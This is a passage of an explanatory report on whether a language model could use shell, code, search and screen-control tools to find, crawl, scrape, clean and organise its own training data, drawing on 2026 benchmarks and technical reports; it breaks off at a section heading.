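# Whether a language model could use computer tools to collect, clean and organise its own training data

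## What the task is and the terms it needs

Training data is the text, code, worked examples and graded tasks from which a large language model gets its abilities. To prepare it, engineers find sources, remove junk and duplicates, decide how much of each kind of data to keep, and write whatever is missing. They do most of this with commands and short programs. Language models can now run commands and write programs too, so the question is whether a model could collect, clean and organise the data for its own training.

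A language model could largely collect, clean and organise its own training data using computer tools. A model that does this works as an agent, which means it runs in a loop with tools, acting, seeing the result and acting again. On small and medium data sets, agents can now carry out every routine step. People still mostly supply the goal, the access to sources and computers, the tests that define success, and the final judgement on whether the data is fit to use. The work suits agents partly because developers often build training data with ad hoc scripts, as Liang, Zhao and colleagues observe in *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026), and coding agents spend most of their time writing, running and repairing scripts.

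### How a model learns from data

A language model works on tokens, units of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. Given a stretch of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really does come next. It then changes the model's weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the true token becomes slightly more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T it is

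L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so surprises dominate.

The formula treats good and bad text alike. Training makes the model more likely to produce whatever the data contains, whether that is a correct proof, a cookie notice or a forged quotation. A page that occurs fifty times counts fifty times. If the data contains an exam question with its answer, the model's exam score rises even if its ability doesn't. Most data preparation deals with these problems before training starts, because removing a bad influence from the weights afterwards is much harder than deleting a file.

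Developers train language models in two broad phases. Pretraining uses a very large, general body of text and produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training uses smaller sets of examples, tasks and graded answers to turn the base model into a useful assistant. If the developer releases its own post-trained version, that version is called the official instruct model, and researchers often use it as the baseline for an agent to beat.

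Pretraining data consists of documents. Post-training data comes in several forms, and each takes different work to prepare. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen data set. Each item is usually a conversation, and training uses the same loss as in pretraining, normally applied only to the reply. For preference training, an item is a prompt with a better and a worse reply. For reinforcement learning, an item is a problem with a way to grade answers. The model produces its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Such an item may contain no text to imitate, and an agent preparing it has to write a working grader, which is closer to software engineering than to editing.

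### How much data there is

The Swiss model family Apertus is a convenient source of current figures because its developers publish the data and code along with the weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.0 was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in over 1,000 languages. For version 1.5, the developers continued pretraining on text, images and audio. Most of the post-training counts below come from *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), a safety study of the same models.

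| Stage | Amount of data | A typical item |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, version 1.0 | 15 trillion tokens | a document |
| Continued pretraining, version 1.5 | about 4 trillion tokens (8-billion-parameter model) or 2 trillion (70-billion) | a document, image or recording |
| Fine-tuning | 3.7 million text conversations, plus image and audio data | a prompt and a reply |
| Reinforcement learning | 349,300 prompts | a problem with a checkable answer |
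| Alignment with the project's published charter (smaller model only) | 8,354 prompts | a request from a safety data set |

Other open models have similar proportions. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, then about 100 billion tokens weighted towards science and reasoning, then fine-tuning data chosen to target the model's weaknesses. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia reports using 20 trillion tokens for a much larger model, favouring variety in the first 15 trillion and quality in the last 5 trillion.

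Fifteen trillion tokens is about 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need some 85,000 years to read them. A model reads far faster, but having it read everything is still impractical. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token and reading takes two, so a model the same size as the one being trained would need about a third of the training run's computation to read the pretraining set once. An agent therefore has to look at samples of pretraining data, write a program to process the rest, and inspect the output. Liang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a funnel, in which rules that need little computation and ordinary database software handle the full volume first, and large models judge or rewrite only what is left near the end. A model can examine every prompt in a set of a few hundred thousand, so the constraint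 mostly disappears at that size.

### The tools

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. The model only produces tokens. When those tokens form a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the model's input and prompts the model for the next step.

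Suppose an agent has to clean an archive of forum pages. It runs commands to list the files and print a few of them. It sees that each one ends in the same block of links, writes a short program to cut the block, and runs the program on a hundred pages. Three come out empty. The agent opens those three, finds an older page layout, adds a case for it and runs the program on the whole archive. The agent has read perhaps a dozen pages out of a million. The quality of the rest depends on how typical that dozen was, which is a weak point in nearly all agent-run data work.

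The example needs only two tools, shell commands and code. Shell commands are typed instructions that tell the operating system to move, count, download or unpack files. The model writes code for anything that no existing command can do. A third tool, web search, finds sources and documentation without needing a visible browser. For example, OpenResearcher, a public data set that Nvidia drew on for Nemotron, records agents that used only three text functions, which searched for pages, opened a page in full and found an exact phrase in it.

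The fourth tool is control of a screen. The harness takes a picture of the screen, the model returns a position to click or keys to press, and the harness carries out the action and takes another picture. This gives the model access to anything a person at a computer can reach, but it requires at least one model call for every click or two.

Most data work needs only commands, code and search, because the raw material already exists as files. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) list the usual sources, which are snapshots of Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), code-hosting sites, and collections of books and scientific papers. A developer can download these in bulk and run the same script on every file. Screen control is worth using in less common cases, for instance when a site shows its records only through an interactive form or a viewer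 has no download button. It is also necessary when the data wanted is itself a record of someone using a screen.

### Three meanings of "its own training data"

Claims that a model "trains itself" often treat three different situations as one. This report distinguishes the preparing model, which collects, cleans or writes the data, from the trained model, which learns from it.

In the literal sense of "own", the model that prepares the data is also the model trained on it. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement in roughly this way, as a loop that a model repeats without continuous human supervision, with each round building on the last. Their definition also allows outside parts, such as teacher models and automatic checkers. The model may get its data by selecting existing material, acting in an environment such as a code interpreter, or generating text from what its weights already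 contain. Selecting material and acting in an environment can bring in information that the model did not have. With generation alone, any gain has to come from sorting or recombining what the model could already produce, so the quality of the sorting matters a great deal.

In a looser sense, a model's own training data includes data for its successor, the next model from the same developer. The model preparing the data doesn't change, but its choices affect the model that replaces it. *Technical primer*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, describes the resulting feedback loop, in which more capable systems do more of the research and the research produces more capable systems. Full automation of this loop, with no need for human intervention, is often called recursive self-improvement. Preparing data is one part of the loop, along with designing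 models, running experiments and building infrastructure.

In the remaining and loosest sense, a strong model prepares data for a separate and usually much smaller student model. Most published experiments test this sense, for practical reasons. Researchers have to train a model on a data set to judge its quality, which takes hours for a small student and months for a leading model. Outsiders also can't retrain the strongest commercial models, because the developers don't release the weights.

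Mixed cases are common in ordinary model development. To train Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia had DeepSeek-V3.2, another company's model, work through tasks in a live terminal, then turned the records into about 370,000 training conversations. The model that prepares the data can also be smaller than the one trained on it. Some of the pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, consists of factual questions generated by a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

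Results with students are good evidence of how well an agent can prepare data, which includes finding sources, writing a working filter and noticing mistakes. They are weaker evidence about self-training. A strong model's answers can teach a weak student new things, but that advantage disappears when the teacher and student are the same model. A recipe that improves a small student also may not improve a large successor, which may already have learned what the recipe teaches.

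### Three degrees of autonomy

How much the agent decides is separate from whose weights change. An agent decides least when it follows a procedure that people designed, as with Nvidia's factual questions. Engineers designed two stages, one to extract informative statements from encyclopedia articles and one to turn each statement into a question. Qwen3 carried out the second stage but decided nothing about the method. A smaller model's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from about 40% to 50% when the engineers added the questions to the last 100 billion tokens of its pretraining.

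At the next level, people state the goal and the agent chooses the procedure. Liang and colleagues propose a data agent of this kind but do not measure how well it performs. A user asks in plain language for a data set on mathematical reasoning, free of duplicates and poor samples, with extra material on the hard problems. The agent looks through the available operations, puts them in order (remove duplicates, filter for quality, add variations, report statistics) and sets the parameters of each. Software then checks that the output of each step fits the next, and a person reviews the plan's quality, suitability and intent before it runs. The reviewer might ask for fewer variations on easy problems, and the agent would revise the plan.

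At the highest degree, the agent would also choose the goal. It might decide that the next model should be better at contract law or Romansh, and accept worse performance at other things. Developers report less autonomy than this. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up. AISI describes the same division of work across the industry, but notes that in some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas.

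How long a system runs unsupervised is a poor measure of its autonomy, because people may have made most of the decisions about what it does. Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement requires only that the loop be automatic once it starts. A program that spends a week generating problems, grading its answers and retraining on the best of them meets that definition, even if people wrote every rule it follows.

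### The steps of the job

In rough order, whoever prepares training data has to do the following.

1. Decide what data is needed, by comparing what the trained model should do with what it does badly now.
2. Collect candidate material from places that permit it, which gives the data pool from which the training set will come.
3. Turn web pages, scanned documents and other files into clean text without losing tables, formulas or code.
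4. Remove exact and near copies, a step known as deduplication.
5. Remove test questions and their answers, or decontaminate the data, so that later scores mean something.
6. Choose which examples to keep, ideally through a data policy, an executable rule that turns the pool into a training set and that others can run again.
7. Set the mixture, meaning the sources in the training set with their proportions and order.
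8. Write synthetic data, training data that a model writes or rewrites, where the pool has gaps, and check that it is correct.
9. Train a trial model on the result and measure what changed.
10. Check the finished set for errors, private information and legal problems, and check how the agent went about producing it.

Real projects usually go through the list more than once. If a trial model performs poorly, researchers return to choosing examples, or to the earlier step of collecting sources. Each repeat uses computing time, often counted in H100-hours, where one H100-hour is an hour of work by one Nvidia H100 chip. The available computing time therefore limits how many trials an agent can run, and so how much it can learn about its own data before it has to commit to a final version.

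## Deciding what data is needed and collecting it

When an agent has a limited number of trials, it does better if it works out what data is missing before collecting any. It runs the trained model on test tasks, sorts the failures by cause, and describes the examples that would have taught the model to succeed. It then searches for data that fits that description.

### From errors to a specification

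Suppose a small model has to make function calls. A function call is structured text that names a program and gives its arguments, so that other software can run it. Some calls have flat arguments, such as a city and a date. In a nested call, arguments contain further arguments. For example, an order contains a customer, the customer has an address, and the address has a postcode. The model attempts 500 test calls and 140 fail. The agent writes a script that groups the failures by error message and depth of nesting. Nearly all the flat calls are correct, but most calls three levels deep fail, usually because the model put the postcode directly under the order.

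The agent then has to separate failures that look alike. The checklist in *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed agent runs, counts a failure as a malformed call only if the model actually sent a call and the tool reported an error in the call's form, such as a missing field or a wrong type. Misreading a tool's output and lacking information the user never supplied, such as a postcode, belong in other categories.

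Some failures have nothing to do with training data. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that repairs small models already in use. The system labels each cluster of failures as either fixable by training or external, meaning caused by something like a faulty prompt or an ambiguous input. If the harness had cut off the end of the function's description, for instance, new data would not help. The system also probes the live model to confirm that a weakness is systematic, and checks the model's earlier training data to decide whether to extend that set or build a new one.

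*ProbeAgent* (2026) offers another way to confirm a pattern. It builds sibling tasks that share the suspected cause but differ in subject, tools or output format, then runs the same agent on them. If the model also misplaces fields in hotel bookings and database queries, it has a problem with nesting in general. If it fails only on orders, a smaller set of examples about orders may be enough.

The agent can now write a specification along these lines:

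- **Behaviour:** given a function description with arguments two to four levels deep, the model puts every value at the level that the description gives.
- **Coverage:** at least 15 subject areas, with a fifth of the examples flat, so that the model keeps its existing ability.
- **Check:** a validator accepts the call, and the values match the user's request.
- **Exclusions:** the 500 test calls and anything close to them.

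The check matters most because it lets the agent count the suitable examples it already has. In *AutoSFT* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an agent stated gaps as constraints that a program could verify, such as repeating an instruction word for word while using no commas. The agent then wrote new examples only where there were too few.

An agent working alone may not diagnose much. He and colleagues first gave a single agent sole responsibility for improving a small model's fine-tuning data, along with a list of the examples that the model got wrong. Over 33 rounds, the agent changed only the proportions of the existing categories, and scores did not improve after round 9. In a later comparison, they added four helper agents, which separately studied the training data, the failures, the training signals and the history of earlier rounds. They measured the effect on IFEval, which tests whether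 a model follows instructions that a program can check. The best score within 30 rounds was 67.1 with the helpers and 60.6 without them. Only one of the four helpers studied failures, so better diagnosis can't explain all of the improvement.

Retraining tests the diagnosis, but a disappointing score can have several causes. According to *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write training data, the diagnosis may have been wrong, the examples may not have shown the intended behaviour, invalid examples may have got through, or the format may not have matched the test. Good scores can also mislead. In *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the largest relative gain was in medicine, and part of it came from a model learning to end its answer with an option letter.

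### Ready-made data sets

The easiest place to look is a public hub, where people have already put data into files that training software can read. The largest is the Hugging Face Hub. An agent can search it and inspect a few rows with a short program:

```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi
from datasets import load_dataset

for d in HfApi().list_datasets(search="function calling", limit=50):
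    print(d.id, d.downloads, d.tags)

rows = load_dataset("owner/name", split="train", streaming=True)
for row in rows.take(20):
    print(row)
```

With `streaming=True`, the agent can read rows one at a time instead of downloading the whole data set. If a data set is a good match, most of its rows may be usable after a change of format. Finding such a data set is the hard part, because the description page, or data set card, is often incomplete. *Better Synthetic Data by Retrieving and Transforming Existing Datasets* (2024) addressed this problem when the Hub had just over 75,000 data sets. Its system found candidates by their descriptions, then used a language model to rerank them based on column names and sample rows.

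ParetoRSI-Gym includes data search in a longer task, in which agents must improve a model in mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science over five rounds. Their sandbox can reach only the Hub. A search operation finds data sets by keyword, tag or other metadata and returns their cards. The agent selects sets, splits or subsets, and a pull operation downloads them for inspection. The agent then adds individual entries to a lasting pool, recording the source of each and the reason for keeping it. Each round allows at most 15 million training tokens and 40,000 entries, and the benchmark rejects entries too similar to the test questions. After training, the agent sees the model's full answers as well as its scores, so it can tell a missing skill from a formatting problem.

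Habit seems to play a large part in which data sets the agents choose. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between two runs as the number of data sets both used, divided by the number either used. It was 0.24 for two runs of the same agent and 0.07 for runs of different agents. Runs improving the same base model overlapped no more than runs improving different ones, though they should have if the agents were choosing data to address the model's weaknesses. The agents also added fewer new sources as the rounds went on.

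In *From Intent to Improvement*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the search step directly with HuDS-Bench, a set of 200 requests for data on the Hub. They scored each ranked list with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant data sets are nearer the top. They also took one request each in mathematics, code and medicine, and trained three base models on up to 2,000 examples from each of the top five results.

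| Search method | Ranking score (NDCG@10) | Average test score after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 43.5 |
| The Hub's full-text search | 0.244 | – |
| Keyword search combined with search by meaning | 0.489 | 49.8 |
| Codex harness | 0.514 | 48.3 |
| Claude Code harness | 0.517 | 49.3 |
| AgenticDS | 0.615 | 52.8 |

Both general-purpose harnesses ran the same open model, GLM-5.2, so their scores don't measure OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. They ranked data sets better than ordinary search did, but models trained on the data they found were no better. AgenticDS, Chen and colleagues' system, also used GLM-5.2 and did better on both measures. It first turns the request into a list of requirements. Ordinary code then runs the search and discards data sets that clearly break a requirement, and the language model scores the rest using the evidence about each one. Without that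 last step, the ranking score fell by 0.149, to below the scores of both general-purpose harnesses.

AgenticDS can also follow recorded links between models and data sets. In a search for the data behind a model named PicoLM-0.5M, text search returned similarly named benchmarks, while AgenticDS found three data sets whose cards never mentioned the model. AgenticDS cost about $20 for all 200 requests, compared with $49 and $112 for the general-purpose agents, mainly because it did not keep rereading the same cards. The training result is less certain than the ranking result because it is based on only three requests.

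*DatasetResearch* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents could find or write a substitute for a data set they could not download. It used 208 requests, each based on an existing data set. Each score was a small model's performance after training on the substitute, divided by its performance after training on the original. On requests that depended on factual knowledge, a search agent using GPT-4o scored 42%, and OpenAI's o3, which wrote 500 examples itself, scored 39%. On requests that depended on reasoning, the scores were 28% for search and 73% for writing.

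Li and colleagues made a harder subset from the 20 requests on which the GPT-4o search agent did worst. The best deep-research system, which searches the web over many steps, scored 22% on it, while o3 scored nearly 50%. Selecting requests this way was bound to put search systems at a disadvantage, and the models are also well over a year old. *InnovatorBench* (2025) turned several of the requests into longer jobs. In one, an agent has 48 hours and eight graphics processors to build a set of medical translations between English and Tamil and train a model on it.

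The difference between knowledge and reasoning is useful for planning what data to collect. Nested function calls follow rules that a strong model already knows, so an agent could write most of the examples itself. It would still need real function descriptions to base them on, which are on the web.

### Web archives

An agent doesn't have to download a whole Common Crawl snapshot to use it, because Common Crawl publishes an index that records where each of its billions of pages sits. To find documentation with real function descriptions, an agent might query the index like this:

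```sql
SELECT url, warc_filename, warc_record_offset, warc_record_length
FROM ccindex
WHERE crawl = 'CC-MAIN-2024-10'
  AND subset = 'warc'
  AND url_path LIKE '%/api-reference/%'
LIMIT 10000;
```

Each result gives an archive file, a starting position and a length, and a short script downloads just those bytes. The archive is fast to use and puts no load on websites. Its snapshots don't change, so another team can rebuild the same collection later. But the yield is low for general text. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) point out in *Craw4LLM* that developers often discard more than 90% of what a crawl collects.

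The archive also lacks good pages whose addresses its crawler had already found. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a Common Crawl Foundation study, compared how fully one crawl covered each host (roughly, each website) with the share of the host's pages that passed a quality filter. The two were almost unrelated (correlation −0.08). Ostendorff estimated that the crawler had found but not fetched 58 million high-quality pages, 62% of them on 6.5% of hosts. News publishers and scholarly repositories were prominent among these hosts. The estimate assumes that a site's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones.

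At 1,000 tokens a page, those pages would hold about 58 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the 15 trillion used to pretrain Apertus 1.0. That is a minor loss for general pretraining, but an agent looking for regional news or specialist research may need the missing pages.

### A fresh crawl

If the archive lacks the right pages or has only old copies, the agent can write its own crawler. The crawler starts with a queue of seed addresses. It takes an address from the queue, fetches the page and saves it. Then it parses the page's code to find links and adds any new addresses to the queue.

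```python
queue, seen, pages = deque(seeds), set(seeds), 0
while queue and pages < 10_000:
    url = queue.popleft()
    if not allowed(url):          # the site's rules for crawlers
        continue
    time.sleep(delay(url))        # politeness limit
    page = requests.get(url, headers={"User-Agent": NAME}, timeout=20)
    save(url, page)
    pages += 1
    for link in extract_links(page):
        if link not in seen:
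            seen.add(link)
            queue.append(link)
```

Politeness limits stop a crawler from overloading a site. The crawler makes few requests at once, pauses between them, and slows down further if the server responds slowly. At one page a second, crawling a million-page site takes about eleven and a half days, so large crawlers work on many sites in parallel.

The order of the queue determines what a limited crawl collects. The program above visits the oldest address in its queue first. Common Crawl gives priority to hosts with high harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily a host can be reached by following links. Each other host adds 1/d to the score, where d is the number of links in the shortest chain from it to the host being scored. Well-connected hosts score highly, but their text may still be poor training data.

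Craw4LLM ranks pages by their likely value for training. After each batch of 10,000 pages, a small classifier scores every newly discovered page, and the crawler follows links from the 10,000 best. Yu and colleagues simulated this on a stored collection of 900 million English pages, stopped after 20 million, and trained a 411-million-parameter model on them. It scored 95% as high as a model trained on a sample from the best tenth of the whole collection. The figure was 78% when the crawler chose pages at random and 70% when it favoured pages with many incoming links.

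The Craw4LLM paper estimates that a crawler that favours pages with many incoming links would have to collect 96 million pages to do as well as Craw4LLM, which needs only 21% as many. That figure excludes pages that Craw4LLM fetched and scored but never used. Including them raises the figure to 48%, so the load on websites falls by about half.

Sampling each site first avoids scoring every page. Ostendorff found that differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in page quality, depending on the classifier. If that share is I, the reliability of an average over k pages is

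kI / (1 + (k − 1)I)

With I = 0.5, reliability is 0.5 after one page, 0.75 after three and 0.91 after ten, so the first few pages add the most information. Ostendorff therefore simulated a crawler that fetched three pages from every host, then crawled the most promising hosts in full. With a small budget, it collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as a crawler that explored every host to the same depth. With a large budget, the advantage shrank to 1.7 times. Ranking hosts by centrality hardly helped.

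An agent could combine these methods by labelling some pages against its specification, training a small classifier on the labels, and using three-page samples to choose sites. But both studies simulated crawling on pages already fetched, so neither dealt with slow servers or politeness limits. Ostendorff also did not train a model on the pages. A crawler also favours the pages its classifier scores highly. One widely used classifier gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005, while another favoured English, so a careless choice of classifier could skew the collection towards or away from a language.

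### Writing scrapers

A crawler saves whole pages, while a scraper extracts particular records from one source, such as the date, place and cause of each accident in a public register. Agents can write scrapers, but the code often fails on real files.

*Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes a system that looked for public records, wrote programs to download and organise them, and published the results without a person approving each one. In 81.5 hours it released 14 data sets, at about $2.74 each including failed attempts. Its search found 54 candidates, 18 of which were built successfully. Of 299 attempts to build a data set, 37 succeeded.

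The design made the task harder than necessary, because the language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, could not run its code while writing it, and errors came back only after a separate machine had tried the program. An agent with a terminal can test a scraper on ten records and fix it immediately. The data sets were also tables for predicting outcomes, such as whether a flight route would survive, rather than text for a language model, but downloading and parsing them is much the same work.

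Code that runs can still collect the wrong records. The documentation for a data set about research grants stated that no outcome had influenced which rows were included, but the program dropped some firms based on their later award records. The reviewing model was given the program and still approved the data set. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the contradiction only through a separate review.

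### Forms, logins and screen control

Some records appear only after a visitor fills in a form, signs in or pays. They take the most effort to collect, but court files, technical standards and specialist databases may exist nowhere else. If the form is public and simple, a script can operate the browser without a model call for every click:

```python
page.get_by_label("Year").select_option("2025")
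page.get_by_role("button", name="Search").click()
rows = page.locator("table tr").all_inner_texts()
```

Screen control is useful when the layout keeps changing, or when the data is in a map or desktop program that the script can't read. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, gives the following percentage scores, with some comparisons to Anthropic's Claude models.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
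|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline part | complete tasks on a computer | 72.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 | – |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | find the right control in a screenshot | 92.7 | 76.9 | – | 87.3 |
| BrowseComp | find obscure facts on the web | 91.5 | 90.4 | 90.8 | 87.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam | complete specialist computer tasks | 59.3 | 53.6 | 55.5 | 48.7 |

Models can now usually find the right button, but they are less reliable at finishing long tasks. The OSWorld score gives partial credit, so 72.6% is not the share of tasks the model finished. The offline part also excludes tasks that need the internet, so it is only indirect evidence about live websites.

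Speed is the tighter limit. GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld task, down from 75 for its predecessor. Collecting one record from a familiar form is much quicker, but an agent that took a minute per record would still gather only 1,440 a day. That could be enough for a small fine-tuning set, but pretraining needs billions of documents.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) classifies browser faults separately from cases where the agent invented data. The distinction matters because a browser fault usually leaves records missing, which someone can discover by counting them. Counting won't reveal invented records, so the agent should save the page or screenshot behind each record for later checking.

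Signing in adds another risk, because an account that can read records may also be able to buy, delete or send things. On an internal OpenAI test designed to provoke harmful mistakes during computer use, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate was 2.4%, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a read-only account is still safer.

### Technical barriers

Many sites limit or refuse automated visits, whether or not the law allows copying their text. An agent that respects those limits has to handle each barrier as follows.

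| Barrier | How it works | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | A file on the site lists the paths that each named crawler may visit. | It reads the file first and skips every path closed to it. |
| Default blocking of AI crawlers | A security service recognises AI crawlers and refuses their requests. | It gets an error in place of the page, records the refusal and leaves the site out. |
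| Rate limit | The server rejects requests that come too fast, often with a waiting time. | It waits and slows down, so a large site may take weeks. |
| CAPTCHA | A puzzle tries to establish that the visitor is a person. | It stops and reports the page to the people in charge. |
| Account check | The site requires a login, proof of identity or payment. | It stops unless the project has an account that permits automated collection. |

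Site owners use robots.txt files to tell crawlers which pages they may visit, but crawlers can ignore these instructions. Owners can enforce their wishes by blocking crawlers, which has become much more common. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites new to its service. A site's refusal of automated visits also applies to an agent that uses an ordinary browser through screen control, because the agent is still automated software.

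These barriers also change what the data contains. Publishers that sell their writing have the most reason to refuse crawlers, so a collection made only from sites that allow crawling is likely to have less professional journalism and more marketing text. An agent should therefore record refusals by site and subject, so that the people running the project can see which parts of the specification still lack data and decide whether to ask for access or pay for a copy.

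Even data hubs have such barriers. Some owners gate their data sets, meaning they approve each user by hand. An agent can read a gated set's card and see that the set meets the specification, but it can't download the files until the owner agrees.

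## Turning web pages and files into clean text

A web page reaches the agent as HTML, the markup that tells a browser what to display and where. Little of it is text worth training on. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set of 7,887 web pages whose HTML averaged 44,706 tokens, of which the main content made up 2,304, or about 5%. The agent has to write a program that extracts this content intact.

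### One page, before and after

Suppose a crawler has saved this page, which is shorter and tidier than most:

```html
<nav><a href="/">Home</a> <a href="/weather">Weather</a> <a href="/shop">Shop</a></nav>
<div class="cookie">We value your privacy. <button>Accept all</button></div>
<h1>Working out wind chill</h1>
<p>By Morag Reid (morag@example.org, 01632 960123)</p>
<p>Wind chill depends on air temperature T (°C) and wind speed v (km/h):</p>
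<script type="math/tex">W = 13.12 + 0.6215T - 11.37v^{0.16} + 0.3965Tv^{0.16}</script>
<table>
<tr><th>T</th><th>20 km/h</th><th>40 km/h</th></tr>
<tr><td>0</td><td>-5</td><td>-7</td></tr>
<tr><td>-10</td><td>-18</td><td>-21</td></tr>
</table>
<pre><code>def chill(t, v):
    w = v ** 0.16
    return 13.12 + 0.6215*t - 11.37*w + 0.3965*t*w</code></pre>
<div class="ad">Thermal socks, 40% off! <a href="/shop">Buy now</a></div>
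<div class="comment">It wis gey cauld on the ben yestreen, an the wind gart it feel waur.</div>
<footer>Share | Print | © 2026</footer>
```

A good cleaning program would turn it into Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings, tables and formulas:

```text
# Working out wind chill

Wind chill depends on air temperature T (°C) and wind speed v (km/h):

$$W = 13.12 + 0.6215T - 11.37v^{0.16} + 0.3965Tv^{0.16}$$

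| T | 20 km/h | 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -5 | -7 |
| -10 | -18 | -21 |

    def chill(t, v):
        w = v ** 0.16
        return 13.12 + 0.6215*t - 11.37*w + 0.3965*t*w

It wis gey cauld on the ben yestreen, an the wind gart it feel waur.
```

The program first removes the menu, cookie notice, advert and footer. Most open data sets use a rule-based extractor for this. jusText, for example, splits a page into blocks and classifies each one by its length, its proportion of very common words such as "the", and its link density (the share of its characters inside links). The menu consists entirely of links, so jusText removes it. Links make up less than a quarter of the advert, so an extractor may need another signal, such as the label `ad` in the markup.

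The same measurements make extractors more likely to discard tables and code, which contain few common words. Extractors that delete all scripts also delete formulas like this one, which is stored in a `script` element where a widely used display program reads it.

Ma and colleagues scored extractors by how closely their output matched versions prepared by people, with 1 as a perfect match. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) instead measured the extractors' effect on training. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on data of which a fifth came from pages with tables, then asked them questions about Wikipedia tables.

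| Extractor | Code | Formulas | Table structure | Table questions right after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jusText | – | – | – | 1.6 |
| Trafilatura | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 3.7 |
| Resiliparse | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 11.9 |
| MinerU-HTML | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.74 | – |

Resiliparse has almost the lowest possible score for table structure but produced the best training data. It separates cells with spaces, which loses the row and column markup but keeps most of the contents. Trafilatura is meant to output proper tables but sometimes loses cell contents. An agent that chose between the two by structure score alone would have picked the one that produced worse training data.

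A PDF records where each character sits on the page, and text extracted from it may not follow the order in which a person reads, so the columns of a two-column article can come out mixed together. A scanned document contains only an image, so the agent has to run character recognition first.

Next, the program identifies the language, usually with a small classifier such as fastText, which uses words and short runs of letters to estimate a probability for each language. The wind-chill page as a whole is clearly English, but if the program checks each line separately, the reader's comment, which is in Scots, might fail the test for English.

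Rules on length and repetition then remove pages with too little to say. A simple version in code is:

```python
def keep(text):
    words = text.split()
    if len(words) < 50:
        return False
    runs = [tuple(words[i:i+5]) for i in range(len(words) - 4)]
    repeated = 1 - len(set(runs)) / len(runs)
    return repeated < 0.2
```

The rule rejects any page that has fewer than 50 words or in which at least a fifth of the five-word sequences repeat an earlier one. It removes a shop page that prints the same delivery notice under forty products, but it also removes song lyrics with a long chorus. The cleaned wind-chill page has about 80 words and symbols, so it passes. If the extractor had lost the formula, table and code, only about 30 would remain and the rule would reject the page.

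Errors in extraction can determine which pages pass later filters. Li and colleagues ran three extractors on the same web pages and applied the same filters to each result. Only 39% of the pages that passed did so with more than one extractor. Combining all three sets gave up to 71% more tokens than a single set, or 58% more after another round of deduplication, and models trained on the combined set did about as well on standard tests.

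Fixed rules that suit one language can also fail in another. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *propella-1* that a rule requiring a full stop fails in languages that don't end sentences with one, and that counting words fails in languages written without spaces. They also cite Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), who built Nvidia's web data set Nemotron-CC and found that standard rules removed 18% of the high-quality tokens.

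The last step removes personal details. A pattern-matching script easily finds the email address and phone number in the byline. Names are harder because the program should remove a private person's name but keep the names of scientists the page discusses. It should also delete the email address without leaving a marker such as [EMAIL], which the trained model might learn to write.

### Three ways to use a model

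An agent could write all of these rules after looking at a few pages, but one set of rules won't suit every website. A language model can help in three ways, which differ mainly in how much of the data it has to read.

| What the model does | What it reads | What processes the full data set | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes cleaning rules as code | a few pages from each site | ordinary programs | a rule meets an unfamiliar layout |
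| Labels a sample | up to about a million documents | a small classifier | the classifier rewards style over substance |
| Rewrites every document | everything | the model itself | altered or invented text |

In *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?*, a survey mostly about data in tables, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that developers increasingly have a large model write a program or teach a smaller model, because both are cheaper than running the large model on every record.

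### Rules written by a model

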